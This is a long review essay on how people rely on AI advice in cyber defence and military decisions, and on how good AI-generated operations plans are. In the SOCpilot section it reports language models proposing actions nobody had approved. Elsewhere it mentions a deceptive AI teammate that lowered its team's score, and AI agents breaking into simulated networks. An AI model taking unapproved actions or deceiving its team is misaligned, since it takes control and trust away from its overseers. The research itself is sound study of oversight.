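Security managers had thought about these risks before most of them used AI much. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, mostly managers, between November 2023 and January 2024. The experts considered five levels of AI autonomy and gave examples of what they would delegate at each.

| Level | What the AI does | What the experts would use it for |
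|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision support | Prepares information | Risk summaries, draft policies |
| 2. Human approval | Proposes an action and waits | Isolating machines or patching software in a major incident |
| 3. Human veto | Acts unless a person stops it | Actions with serious or lasting consequences |
| 4. Execute and inform | Acts, then reports | Configuring firewalls, automated security testing |
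| 5. Full automation | Acts without reporting each step | Continuous monitoring, managing user privileges |

The experts cared a great deal about whether an action was reversible. If an attack could do serious damage and the AI's response was easy to undo, they preferred responding too early to responding too late. In the hospital, isolating an office laptop is easy to undo. Disconnecting the whole network is harder to classify, because staff can restore the connection in minutes but cannot undo a delay to an ambulance.

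One expert summed up the general attitude as "never trust, and verify". Roch and colleagues point out that if people always verify, the AI saves them little work and may act too late in an emergency. The experts expected to check a tool less as it proved reliable, much as they would with a new employee.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated operations centre where analysts at first reviewed every alert flagged by an assistant called CyberAlly. By the final scenario, CyberAlly handled most routine work on its own. The paper reports few misclassifications, but the study had no comparison group of analysts who kept checking. A good record on phishing emails is also weak evidence of how a tool will handle an intruder with an administrator's account.

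When Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026, some were using language models in daily operations. One international company had automated part of its response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when an account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Most interviewees still wanted people to verify the output. A majority thought the tools should err towards false alarms, because a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary review. But more false alarms give tired analysts more to review, which makes each one harder to check and could lead to the shortcuts the interviewees feared.

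In the interviews, practitioners also thought language models were most useful to junior analysts, but some said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. If a security centre assigns the tool to its newest staff, its main users will be the analysts least able to correct it.

### Human defenders with AI teammates

People who plan to work carefully with AI may not do so under pressure. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour contest to solve security puzzles. Many intended to work cooperatively with an AI assistant, but teams handed it more whole tasks as the contest went on. Afterwards, participants trusted its output less than they had before the contest. This is further evidence that how much people rely on AI does not always match how much they trust it.

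Delegating more may have been right, since AI agents working alone on the same puzzles beat most of the human teams, and the strongest agent would have finished second. Tang and colleagues trace many of the assistant's failures to vague or incomplete requests from the players. Less experienced players also went "answer shopping", repeating a request in the hope of a better result. That does little harm in a contest where players learn immediately whether an answer is correct. The hospital's analyst gets no such feedback, and if she keeps asking until the tool recommends what she already wanted to do, she may mistake that recommendation for evidence that her plan is right.

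Games that simulate network defence give researchers more control. In *A Cybersecurity Game to Probe Human-AI Teaming*, by Olla, Hand and colleagues, 27 students set firewall rules to block malicious traffic and could take suggestions from a "human" or an AI teammate. Software played both teammates, and each was right 80% of the time. Eighteen students mainly chose the AI, the opposite of the preference in van Gerwen's experiment. However, a split of 18 to 9 could easily be due to chance, and seven students did not believe the set-up. About half of the students expected the AI to be more accurate at this task, so beliefs about competence may explain the choice here too. Olla and colleagues do not report how often students accepted wrong suggestions, although students could compare each suggestion with the malicious traffic on the same screen.

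In each round of Aref and colleagues' game, 80 online workers from the software and IT industry each protected one of six points in a network against a learning AI attacker. Half of them also saw a model's forecasts of how the attack might move. Players who saw the forecasts did not reliably protect more data than those who didn't. The players had chosen which version to join, and the study was large enough to detect only a fairly big effect. For most of the game the attacker also moved partly at random, which made its moves harder to forecast. The game never recommended a particular move, so the study could not measure whether players followed bad advice.

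Exercises with professional teams are more realistic but much smaller. In 2022, Blakely, Billings and colleagues tested a prototype defence agent with six teams that monitored simulated power grids (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). With so few teams, even a large benefit would be hard to distinguish from differences in skill between teams.

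The design of the AI teammate also matters. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024) tested a model of human learning that made defensive decisions similar to those of human players, as a step towards agents that can work with people. A teammate that makes decisions like its human partner may be easier to understand and predict, but it is also more likely to miss the same attacks as that partner.

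Aref and colleagues cite one experiment that comes closer to testing wrong advice. In it, a deceptive AI teammate could lower its team's score over successive rounds.

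## Are AI-generated operations plans good enough to accept?

Accepting a plan is overreliance only if the plan is flawed, so judging whether people trust AI planners too much requires knowing how good the plans are. Suppose an officer approves 95 of 100 plans. She has accepted at most 3 flawed plans if 97 of the 100 are sound, but at least 47 if only 48 are sound.

Few researchers have measured the quality of AI plans for cyber operations. The most direct attempt is a Finnish study of plans for a large defensive exercise, but it has a serious gap on the human side.

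### AI plans for Locked Shields

In NATO's Locked Shields exercise, national teams defend a fictional country's military systems and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In 2025, all 17 defending teams received the same scenario, rules of engagement and operations order, the document that sets out what a team has to achieve. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026) had AI agents write plans for the same exercise.

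The researchers built five agents, each with more help than the last. The first had a simple prompt and the second a more careful one. The third could also search a store of documents, and the fourth had the most relevant material placed directly in its instructions. The fifth revised its plan after a separate tool had looked for weaknesses by projecting how the enemy would respond. The researchers ran each agent three times on each of three language models (GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1) and kept the most comprehensive and coherent plan from each set of three, which left 15 plans.

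Three professionals who had led their own countries' teams at Locked Shields scored each plan from 1 to 10. They also judged whether the plan was executable, put the right systems first, and had reasonable staffing, answering "yes", "partially" or "no" on each point.

The fourth agent did best, scoring 7 out of 10 overall and 80% for executability. With GPT-5 it also got full marks for its priorities. The 80% averages the experts' answers, counting "yes" as 1 and "partially" as 0.5, so it means that they leaned towards yes, not that four plans in five would work.

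All the other agents invented some of the systems to be defended or left some out. The fifth agent started from the fourth's good plan and made it worse. It focused on technical details, some of them invented, and no longer listed everything the team had to defend. An extra round of automated criticism therefore doesn't guarantee a better plan.

Staffing was the weakest area. The agents proposed teams 85% smaller than the 2025 average. The most successful human teams were also smaller than average, but only by 23%. Teams have grown more than tenfold in ten years, and Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models learned from older data. Nearly all the AI plans also had a flat hierarchy, whereas more than 81% of the real teams had a layer of operations leaders between the commander and the squads. A team as small as the agents proposed may not need that layer, so the flat hierarchy could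 be a result of the staffing error.

#### The missing human plans

The researchers did not have the teams' plans, although the abstract describes a comparison with plans made by leading experts. They reconstructed the teams' main decisions from reports the teams wrote after the exercise. The three experts scored only the AI plans, so we don't know what score they would have given a human plan. A 7 may be as good as a typical team's plan or well below it, depending on how strictly the experts mark.

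The scorers saw only AI-generated plans, and the researchers don't report trying to hide that AI had written them. If an AI label makes people more critical, as the Dutch threat-report experiment suggests, the scores may be a little low.

Keeping the best of three attempts, by contrast, raises the scores. If an agent writes a usable plan half the time, and the person choosing can recognise it, the best of three attempts will be usable 87.5% of the time ($1 - 0.5^3$). The researchers found that quality varied a lot between attempts, so an officer who asks for only one plan should expect it to score lower than the published results. They also conclude that AI can greatly speed up planning, but they report no planning times for the agents or the teams.

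Nobody carried out the plans either, and even experts can misjudge a plan on paper. *IFPV* (2026) compared how a language model, human experts and a detailed simulation ranked seven AI-generated combat plans. The language model ranked fourth a plan that failed in the simulation with severe losses. The experts' ranking was closer to the simulation's, but they ranked another plan above the one that performed best. Seven plans are too few to estimate how often experts are wrong, and simulations have errors too.

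### Which decisions a plan has to get right

The Finnish study scored priorities and staffing because an earlier study from the same group had identified them as two of a cyber defence leader's most important decisions. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Defensive Cyber Operations Decision-Making Model* (2025), Sarjakivi, Ihanus and Moilanen presented 17 professionals from seven countries with a model of how such leaders make decisions. They had built it by observing leaders at Locked Shields in 2023.

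The model has two processes. In the primary process, the leader plans the operation, rehearses it, carries it out and reports on it. The secondary process starts when the attacker does something the plan did not cover. The leader then has to limit the damage and get the operation back on course, usually with less time and a poorer understanding of cause and effect.

All 17 professionals on the panel considered the model valid, and all 16 who answered thought it would transfer to real operations, in some cases after changes. Eight of those 16 would use it only for particular kinds of work, such as hunting for hidden intruders. The support is weaker than the unanimity suggests because the researchers found some of the panel through other members' recommendations, 12 of the 17 had taken part in the Locked Shields exercise, and nobody tested whether leaders decide better with the model than without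 it. Five members said the exercise reflected real operations poorly. Teams there work in isolation from the owners of the systems and can, for example, leave a whole region without electricity for long periods.

The list of important decisions is more useful for judging AI plans. Nine professionals named priorities, nine named staffing and other resources, and nine named the right response to the attacker. Six mentioned when to report to superiors, and five mentioned whether the leader needs more authority. The comparison of AI plans covered only priorities and resources. The hospital's choice at two in the morning is about the right response and whether the analyst has the authority to make it. Even a perfect score in the Finnish study would therefore be weak evidence of how good an AI tool's advice would be that night.

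### The US Air Force trials

The closest comparison outside cyber operations comes from three experiments that the US Air Force ran in 2025, which included human plans, unlike the Finnish study. In these experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies built planning tools and military personnel worked on the same kinds of problem.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
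|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI speed | 10 options in about 8 seconds | "Up to 90 percent faster", in under a minute |
| Viable human options | No figure published | 48% |
| Viable AI options | 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |

Some news reports on DASH-3 swap the two AI figures. The fullest account, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, and the Air Force's own article, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, agree that 90% refers to speed and 97% to the share of the best tool's options that were viable and tactically valid. The speed figure is imprecise. A 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, also said that the tools took less than one.

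Human planners therefore produced a sound option about half the time, and the best tool almost always did. An officer who preferred the human options simply because people wrote them would have chosen unsound options much more often than one who relied on the best tool.

However, 48% is a poor estimate of what a good staff can do, because the humans worked under difficult conditions. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and an hour to solve them. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. They could not use their usual classified networks and data, and the organisers wanted them under stress. Everyone also received about 20 pages of new material, and people forgot or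 misremembered much of it when they needed it.

The data was new to the tools too, but the winning company's developers had prepared for it by cleaning up the spreadsheets and putting the written guidance into a form their software could use. The published comparison also sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Neither account reports the other tools' results, the number of options behind each percentage, or whether the judges knew which options came from software.

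More time would probably have helped the humans, so we can infer little from the result about a staff that has a week to plan. It may be more relevant to the hospital, where an analyst on the night shift could also be inexperienced, tired and short of time. But the DASH tools had a table of each weapon's probability of defeating a given target, and a hospital has no comparable table for the measures it might take against an intruder.

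The software's results in DASH-2 had been less favorable. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said the AI options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as humans. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had many errors.

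Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of the solutions were valid, more than 1,800 would be invalid, and no staff could read them all to find out which. Even if 97% were valid, more than 180 would be invalid. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output to Henley as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

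### From AI assistance to AI agents

Evidence about AI's technical competence in cyber operations comes mainly from tests of attacking skill, and it has changed quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to find out whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. In the resulting study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not.

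People with AI were generally not significantly more likely to complete an attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical skills. The trial could easily have missed real effects of that size. With about 78 people with AI and 78 without, it was likely to detect only differences of around 20 points or more, and the threshold for novices alone would be higher. The models' safeguards also hindered the people with AI, half of whom had at least one request refused.

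In a follow-up that RAND published in June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same challenges that the human participants had been given eight hours to attempt. The agents, which ran on models available in April, solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the people had limited the AI's performance. The models were newer, and they worked as agents that could run software themselves instead of as chatbots that advised someone. Testing the new models as chatbots with a fresh group of participants would separate the two effects. One model also built on progress that another had left behind on the same target, so not every success started from scratch. Nobody was defending the targets, which makes the challenges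 easier than a real operation.

In December 2026, the UK institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models' safeguards were off, and no security team was defending the network. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

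If people judge AI planners by GPT-5, the strongest model in the Finnish study, their opinion could therefore be badly out of date. But breaking into a network is a narrow goal with a clear end point, and a model that does it well may still plan operations poorly.

### Reading the situation

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on military planning, including one of those two, GPT-6 Astra. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff reads the whole situation and defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for the models' briefs. A language model graded the briefs. Its agreement with four human planners was only moderate, about the same as their agreement with each other.

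The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in coverage of the required content but made the fewest of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance. Across the main models, the briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document answered outright, but only 33% of those that required a judgment not found in any document. The models were good at repeating the limits on an operation but poor at working out what the commander would need to know before deciding.

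About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one scenario, a table listed seven partner governments, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 referred only to "willing regional partners". That phrase isn't false, and a busy commander would probably not notice the omission, but a staff could not plan from it. To notice such an omission, a reader has to know the documents nearly as well as the brief's writer should.

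Like the Finnish study, MA-Bench has no human plans for comparison, partly because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so a human staff might also score 62%. This score is compatible with the 97% in DASH-3 because the problems there were narrower, the winning company had prepared the data, and an option could be viable without being complete.

### Sound plans that someone should refuse

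A plan can work as designed and still deserve rejection because it is illegal, does political damage, or achieves something other than what the commander wanted. Most scores of plan quality measure these problems badly or not at all.

Authority is the easiest of these to check. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two language models write response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector security operations centre. The models could choose from five actions, two of which required someone's approval. Without the centre's rules in the instructions, 54% of one model's plans and 36% of the other's included an action that nobody had approved. Adding the rules lowered the first model's rate to 47% but raised the second's to 87%.

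The analysts' responses to the same incidents broke no approval rules, but that comparison favours the analysts because the researchers had no approval logs and assumed that analysts had permission when they isolated a machine. The difference in restoring machines to service is more convincing. Such restorations accounted for 431 of the 466 violations, and no analyst's record included one. Even so, an unapproved action may be a good idea that needs approval. The AI plans also had a technical weakness, as 515 of the 800 left out a reset of administrators' passwords that the analysts had carried out. That omission would be serious at the hospital, where the intruder is using an administrator's account.

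Assessing a plan's legality takes more judgment. For *WARBENCH* (2026), three experts in military law turned broad legal principles into checklists, which a language model then applied to AI-generated courses of action. A checklist can establish whether a plan accounts for a protected site such as a hospital, but it is less suited to deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, a question on which lawyers may disagree.

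MA-Bench covers politics and purpose more thoroughly than most tests do. In one of its scenarios, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba and has also asked its staff to prepare plans for regime change in case the president later orders it. A good brief has to keep the two apart, because mixing them would support Russia and China's claim that the protection is a pretext for an invasion. A plan could fail on this point even if it positioned every ship correctly. The scenario also tests whether the brief explains how the commander's approach, protecting civilians, would weaken the regime. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would itself weaken the regime.

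A plan to disconnect the hospital's network could remove the intruder within a minute and score highly for doing so. But the goal was to keep patients safe, so the duty director would be right to reject the plan if it stopped ambulances from messaging the emergency department.

An experiment that scores plans only on technical soundness would count any rejection of a technically sound plan as underreliance, even if the official had good reason to reject it. Suppose 100 plans are technically sound, but 10 are illegal or defeat the purpose of the operation. An official who rejected exactly those 10 would have an underreliance rate of 10%, while one who approved all 100 without reading them would have a rate of zero.

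## Do findings from other military decisions carry over to cyber operations?

Most experiments on cyber decisions are small, and few deliberately give participants wrong advice. Researchers have tested larger groups on other military choices, such as identifying an aircraft or approving a strike. The Air Force trials don't help here because they scored plans rather than people's reactions to them. In the larger experiments, some participants followed wrong advice, some resisted AI and some ignored it, so applying any of these results to cyber operations requires some idea of why the responses differed.

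### Identifying aircraft

The largest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures and decided whether the aircraft shown belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures, learning after each whether they were right. In the next ten rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds per picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

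The advice was wrong about half of the time, whether it came from a human or an AI. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was described as having been through "extensive testing and training", but more often for an AI when the adviser was described as still in training. The effect of the human or AI label therefore depended on the adviser's stated competence, which fits the suspicion that van Gerwen's students were partly deferring to an analyst's 15 years of experience.

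Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it. They scored background from 0 to 1 based on experience with AI or programming, familiarity from news and conversation, and two quiz questions. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to use it sensibly. As expected, the estimated probability of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least background to 25% for those with more, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

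The falling part of the curve is less secure than the rising part. In the equation behind it, a background score of $B$ changes the log-odds of switching by

$$1.289\,B - 1.547\,B^2,$$

which peaks at a score of about 0.42. About three-quarters of the scores were below 0.32, so the decline rests on a minority of participants. (The raw averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.23.) The equation gives 16% only at a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86, where it gives about 19%.

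Some switches correct a mistake, so switching is also an imperfect measure of overreliance. The share of AI-prompted switches that were correct is a better test of calibration. Among participants who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This supports Horowitz and Kahn's view that knowledge helps people use AI advice, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

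Many participants had good reason to be unsure. Even with the evidence in front of them, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, only slightly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

#### The West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could work out the right answer from the picture.

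The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These are apparently shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. In a second analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

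Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. That finding is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadets. The cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easy rounds (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9), and the analysis covers 516. About 258 of the 516 would have had correct advice, and the researchers count 229 of those as rejections. Since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, in many of those 229 rounds they were probably keeping an answer that was already right. The figure therefore can't show how often they refused a correction they needed.

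Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in training, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

The comparison can't establish that West Point's training, which includes AI, caused the difference. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with (the public got 52% of the practice aircraft right), they answered three years later, and they came from one country instead of nine. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, though this analysis looked for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curved one.

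### Approving strikes

Identifying an aircraft is a question of fact. Someone approving a strike must also decide whether the target is worth the harm to civilians, and soldiers who made this decision tended towards the opposite of automation bias.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*,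 2026). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is the strongest evidence that military personnel can be reluctant to act on AI advice, because the sample is large and the interface was realistic. But the refusals were not necessarily mistakes, since reasonable officers can disagree about how much civilian harm a target justifies. The lower approval rate also does not rule out overreliance, because soldiers who are more sceptical of the AI might still approve most of its bad recommendations.

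The researchers also tested the effect of giving participants more information about the basis for a recommendation. According to the abstract, these "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky goes further and writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. But closing the gap doesn't necessarily improve decisions. If the extra detail persuaded soldiers to approve more of the AI's strikes, it helped when the strikes were justified and did harm when they weren't.

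#### What senior officers say they trust

Civilian deaths also mattered a great deal to the officers surveyed in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In this conjoint survey, run in October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals, read nine descriptions of a military AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in each. Nine features of the descriptions varied at random. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

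| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

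Officers trusted systems with shared control more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. They did not trust a system more when China or Russia had also adopted it, which counts against the idea that fear of an arms race makes officers accept AI.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. However, the officers read about technology that the Army was using against an enemy, and no AI advised them. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The descriptions also gave the number of civilians killed, which a commander would learn only after the technology was used. The largest effect may therefore reflect disapproval of the outcome as much as distrust of the AI.

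### When people can see for themselves

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference. In 2024 in Australia, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. They controlled a crosshair with a mouse, as if firing a remote weapon to protect colleagues, and had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. A stranger appeared with a weapon or with something harmless, such as a camera. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

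Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves, partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

If so, the trainees often misjudged what they saw. The published estimates imply that, in the clearer version of one set of clips, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes. In the other set, the trainees were right about 95% of the time, so the labels had little room to improve their decisions.

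The experiments were too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation from the published standard errors for the first set of experiments suggests that the odds of a right decision could have been twice as high with correct labels as with incorrect ones without the study detecting it. The labels also only named objects, and a system that recommended "do not shoot" might have had more influence.

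*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports two experiments in which intelligence professionals could also inspect the evidence themselves. In the first, they counted four-door cars in blurry satellite images while an AI suggested a number. Some saw only the suggestion. Others saw statistics from six models and could work out which model's answer to prefer. Those who saw the statistics counted more accurately and said they relied more on the AI. But their answers were no closer to its suggestions, so the improvement did not come from following the AI more. Perhaps the statistics made people look harder at the images.

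In the second experiment, professionals counted errors in a text. Those who could choose between the simple and the detailed format were more accurate than those who could not, whichever format they chose.

#### Feeling like an expert

Hood also tested whether people use AI differently when they merely believe they are experts. Online workers played film executives who used a poster and an AI's recommendation to decide whether to produce a film. Hood first gave some of them tips that helped them pass a quiz and gave others useless tips. Only the first group came to see themselves as experts, although neither set of tips was meant to help with the film decisions.

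The self-described non-experts accepted more AI recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task, for example from words to percentages. The result was borderline among 103 people (p = 0.07) but appeared again among 157. Because Hood assigned the feeling of expertise at random, the experiment gives clearer evidence of cause than Whyte's results on real expertise. It can't show who used the advice better, because the "right" answer was only what most other people had chosen.

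The finding suggests that redesigning a tool's interface could lead a security team's junior analysts to accept more of the tool's recommendations for a while, even though they are no better than before.

### An adversary's AI in a crisis

*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They acted for a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was under threat from a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group was told how much the rival used AI.

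In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each group combined different kinds of response. In discussion, the group that knew less wanted more diplomatic contact and more intelligence about the rival's AI.

The sample is too small to support CSIS's conclusion that this is evidence against the view that AI inherently makes crises more dangerous. With about 15 players in each group, the games could reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more, and players who discuss a crisis together don't make fully independent choices. The games also provide little evidence about how people respond to AI advice, because the AI belonged to the enemy.

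Findings from other military decisions are more useful as a warning about what to look for in a cyber plan. Wargame players worried that the rival's automated warning systems might misread extra surveillance flights. CSIS also cautions that attacking a rival's networks could blind it and set off an automated nuclear response. A plan to disable enemy sensors could work as intended and still create that danger, so an official should ask how the enemy's software would respond.

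### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement.

| Decision | Participants | Form of the AI | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an aircraft | 9,000 adults, 236 cadets | A short description and its advice | Changing an answer |
| Approve a strike | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Replica of a targeting system | Approval |
| Shoot or hold fire | 81 trainee officers | Labels on a video | Correct decisions |
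| Count cars or errors | Intelligence professionals | A suggested number | Accuracy and reliance |
| Rate an AI technology | War-college officers | A written description | Stated trust |

Some of the remaining differences probably come from the decisions themselves. Higher stakes seem to make people more reluctant to act on AI advice. The best evidence comes from the strike experiments, which allow a comparison within the same research rather than between different studies. Aversion in those experiments was strongest when collateral damage was high.

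Difficulty had the opposite effect in the aircraft survey, where people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But the harder rounds always came last, so tiring of the task may have contributed.

People who can judge the evidence themselves need advice less. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly later switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The Australian trainees went further and seem to have ignored the AI. Their confidence was often misplaced, so being able to see the evidence makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

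The effect of experience is harder to isolate because none of these studies randomly assigned people to military training. The cadets did better than the public, but the two groups differed in many ways. Soldiers, cadets and intelligence professionals also have different kinds of experience.

It also matters whether people use an AI or only read about one. Surveys of trust may overstate how often officers would reject an AI's advice at work, because a war-college officer can say they distrust an autonomous system without consequence, while an officer who has to make a decision in ten minutes, with no analysis but the AI's, has more to lose by ignoring it.

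### From an aircraft to a cyber plan

Some cyber decisions resemble the aircraft task. When the hospital's analyst asks whether a suspicious login came from a contractor, there is a right answer, and the logs or a phone call may reveal it. The West Point results suggest that trained people can resist wrong advice on questions like this. The results are less informative about the next decision, whether to disconnect the hospital, because no single piece of evidence settles it.

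A plan also contains many judgments, whereas a cadet could see the whole aircraft problem on one screen. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, one of them is wrong, and the analyst has time to check five. If she picks the five at random, she finds the bad step only a quarter of the time, even if she never makes a mistake when checking. The cadets' low rate of overreliance on single pictures could therefore become a high rate on long plans, even if people were no more inclined to trust the AI.

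The number of decisions adds to this problem. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI that produces 50 a day, roughly 180 times as many. Participants in the aircraft and video experiments each made about a dozen decisions, but a security team may face hundreds of alerts in a shift, too many to check with the same care.

#### Hidden harm

The aversion in the strike experiments may be the finding most likely to reverse in cyber operations. It was strongest when collateral damage was high, which means participants had some idea of the harm. A plan to disconnect the hospital may list servers and commands without mentioning delayed ambulances. If reluctance depends on seeing the likely harm, the duty director would approve such a plan more readily than one that estimated how many patients it would affect.

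Refusing a plan also has different consequences in cyber defence. A soldier who rejects a strike at least avoids causing civilian deaths with it, while a director who rejects a plan to remove an intruder leaves the intruder in the network. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. This would favour refusal in both cases, but the director knows an attack is under way and may find it harder to see doing nothing as safe.

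Offensive cyber operations are closer to strikes, since refusing one usually causes no immediate damage. Aversion might carry over to a plan to shut down an enemy power station, where the danger to civilians is obvious. It is less likely to carry over to a plan to corrupt a database that, unknown to the commander, a hospital also uses.

#### No direct view

The Australian trainees could compare the labels with a person on the screen, but a cyber analyst can't observe a network directly. She sees logs, alerts and diagrams, all produced by software, and the AI may have selected which ones to show her. The trainees' indifference to AI input is therefore a poor guide to how she would respond to it.

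Late feedback also makes it harder for the analyst to judge her own ability. Participants in the aircraft survey learned during practice how good they were, and those who did well generally changed their answers less often. The analyst seldom gets such feedback, so her confidence could come from seniority or a run of quiet nights. Hood's experiment suggests that even an unfounded feeling of expertise can affect how people use advice.

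#### What should carry over

Information about reliability should also matter in cyber operations. The public and the cadets followed advisers more often when the advisers were described as extensively tested, and the war-college officers trusted precise systems more. Because the groups and tasks differed, the pattern probably doesn't depend on aircraft or strikes.

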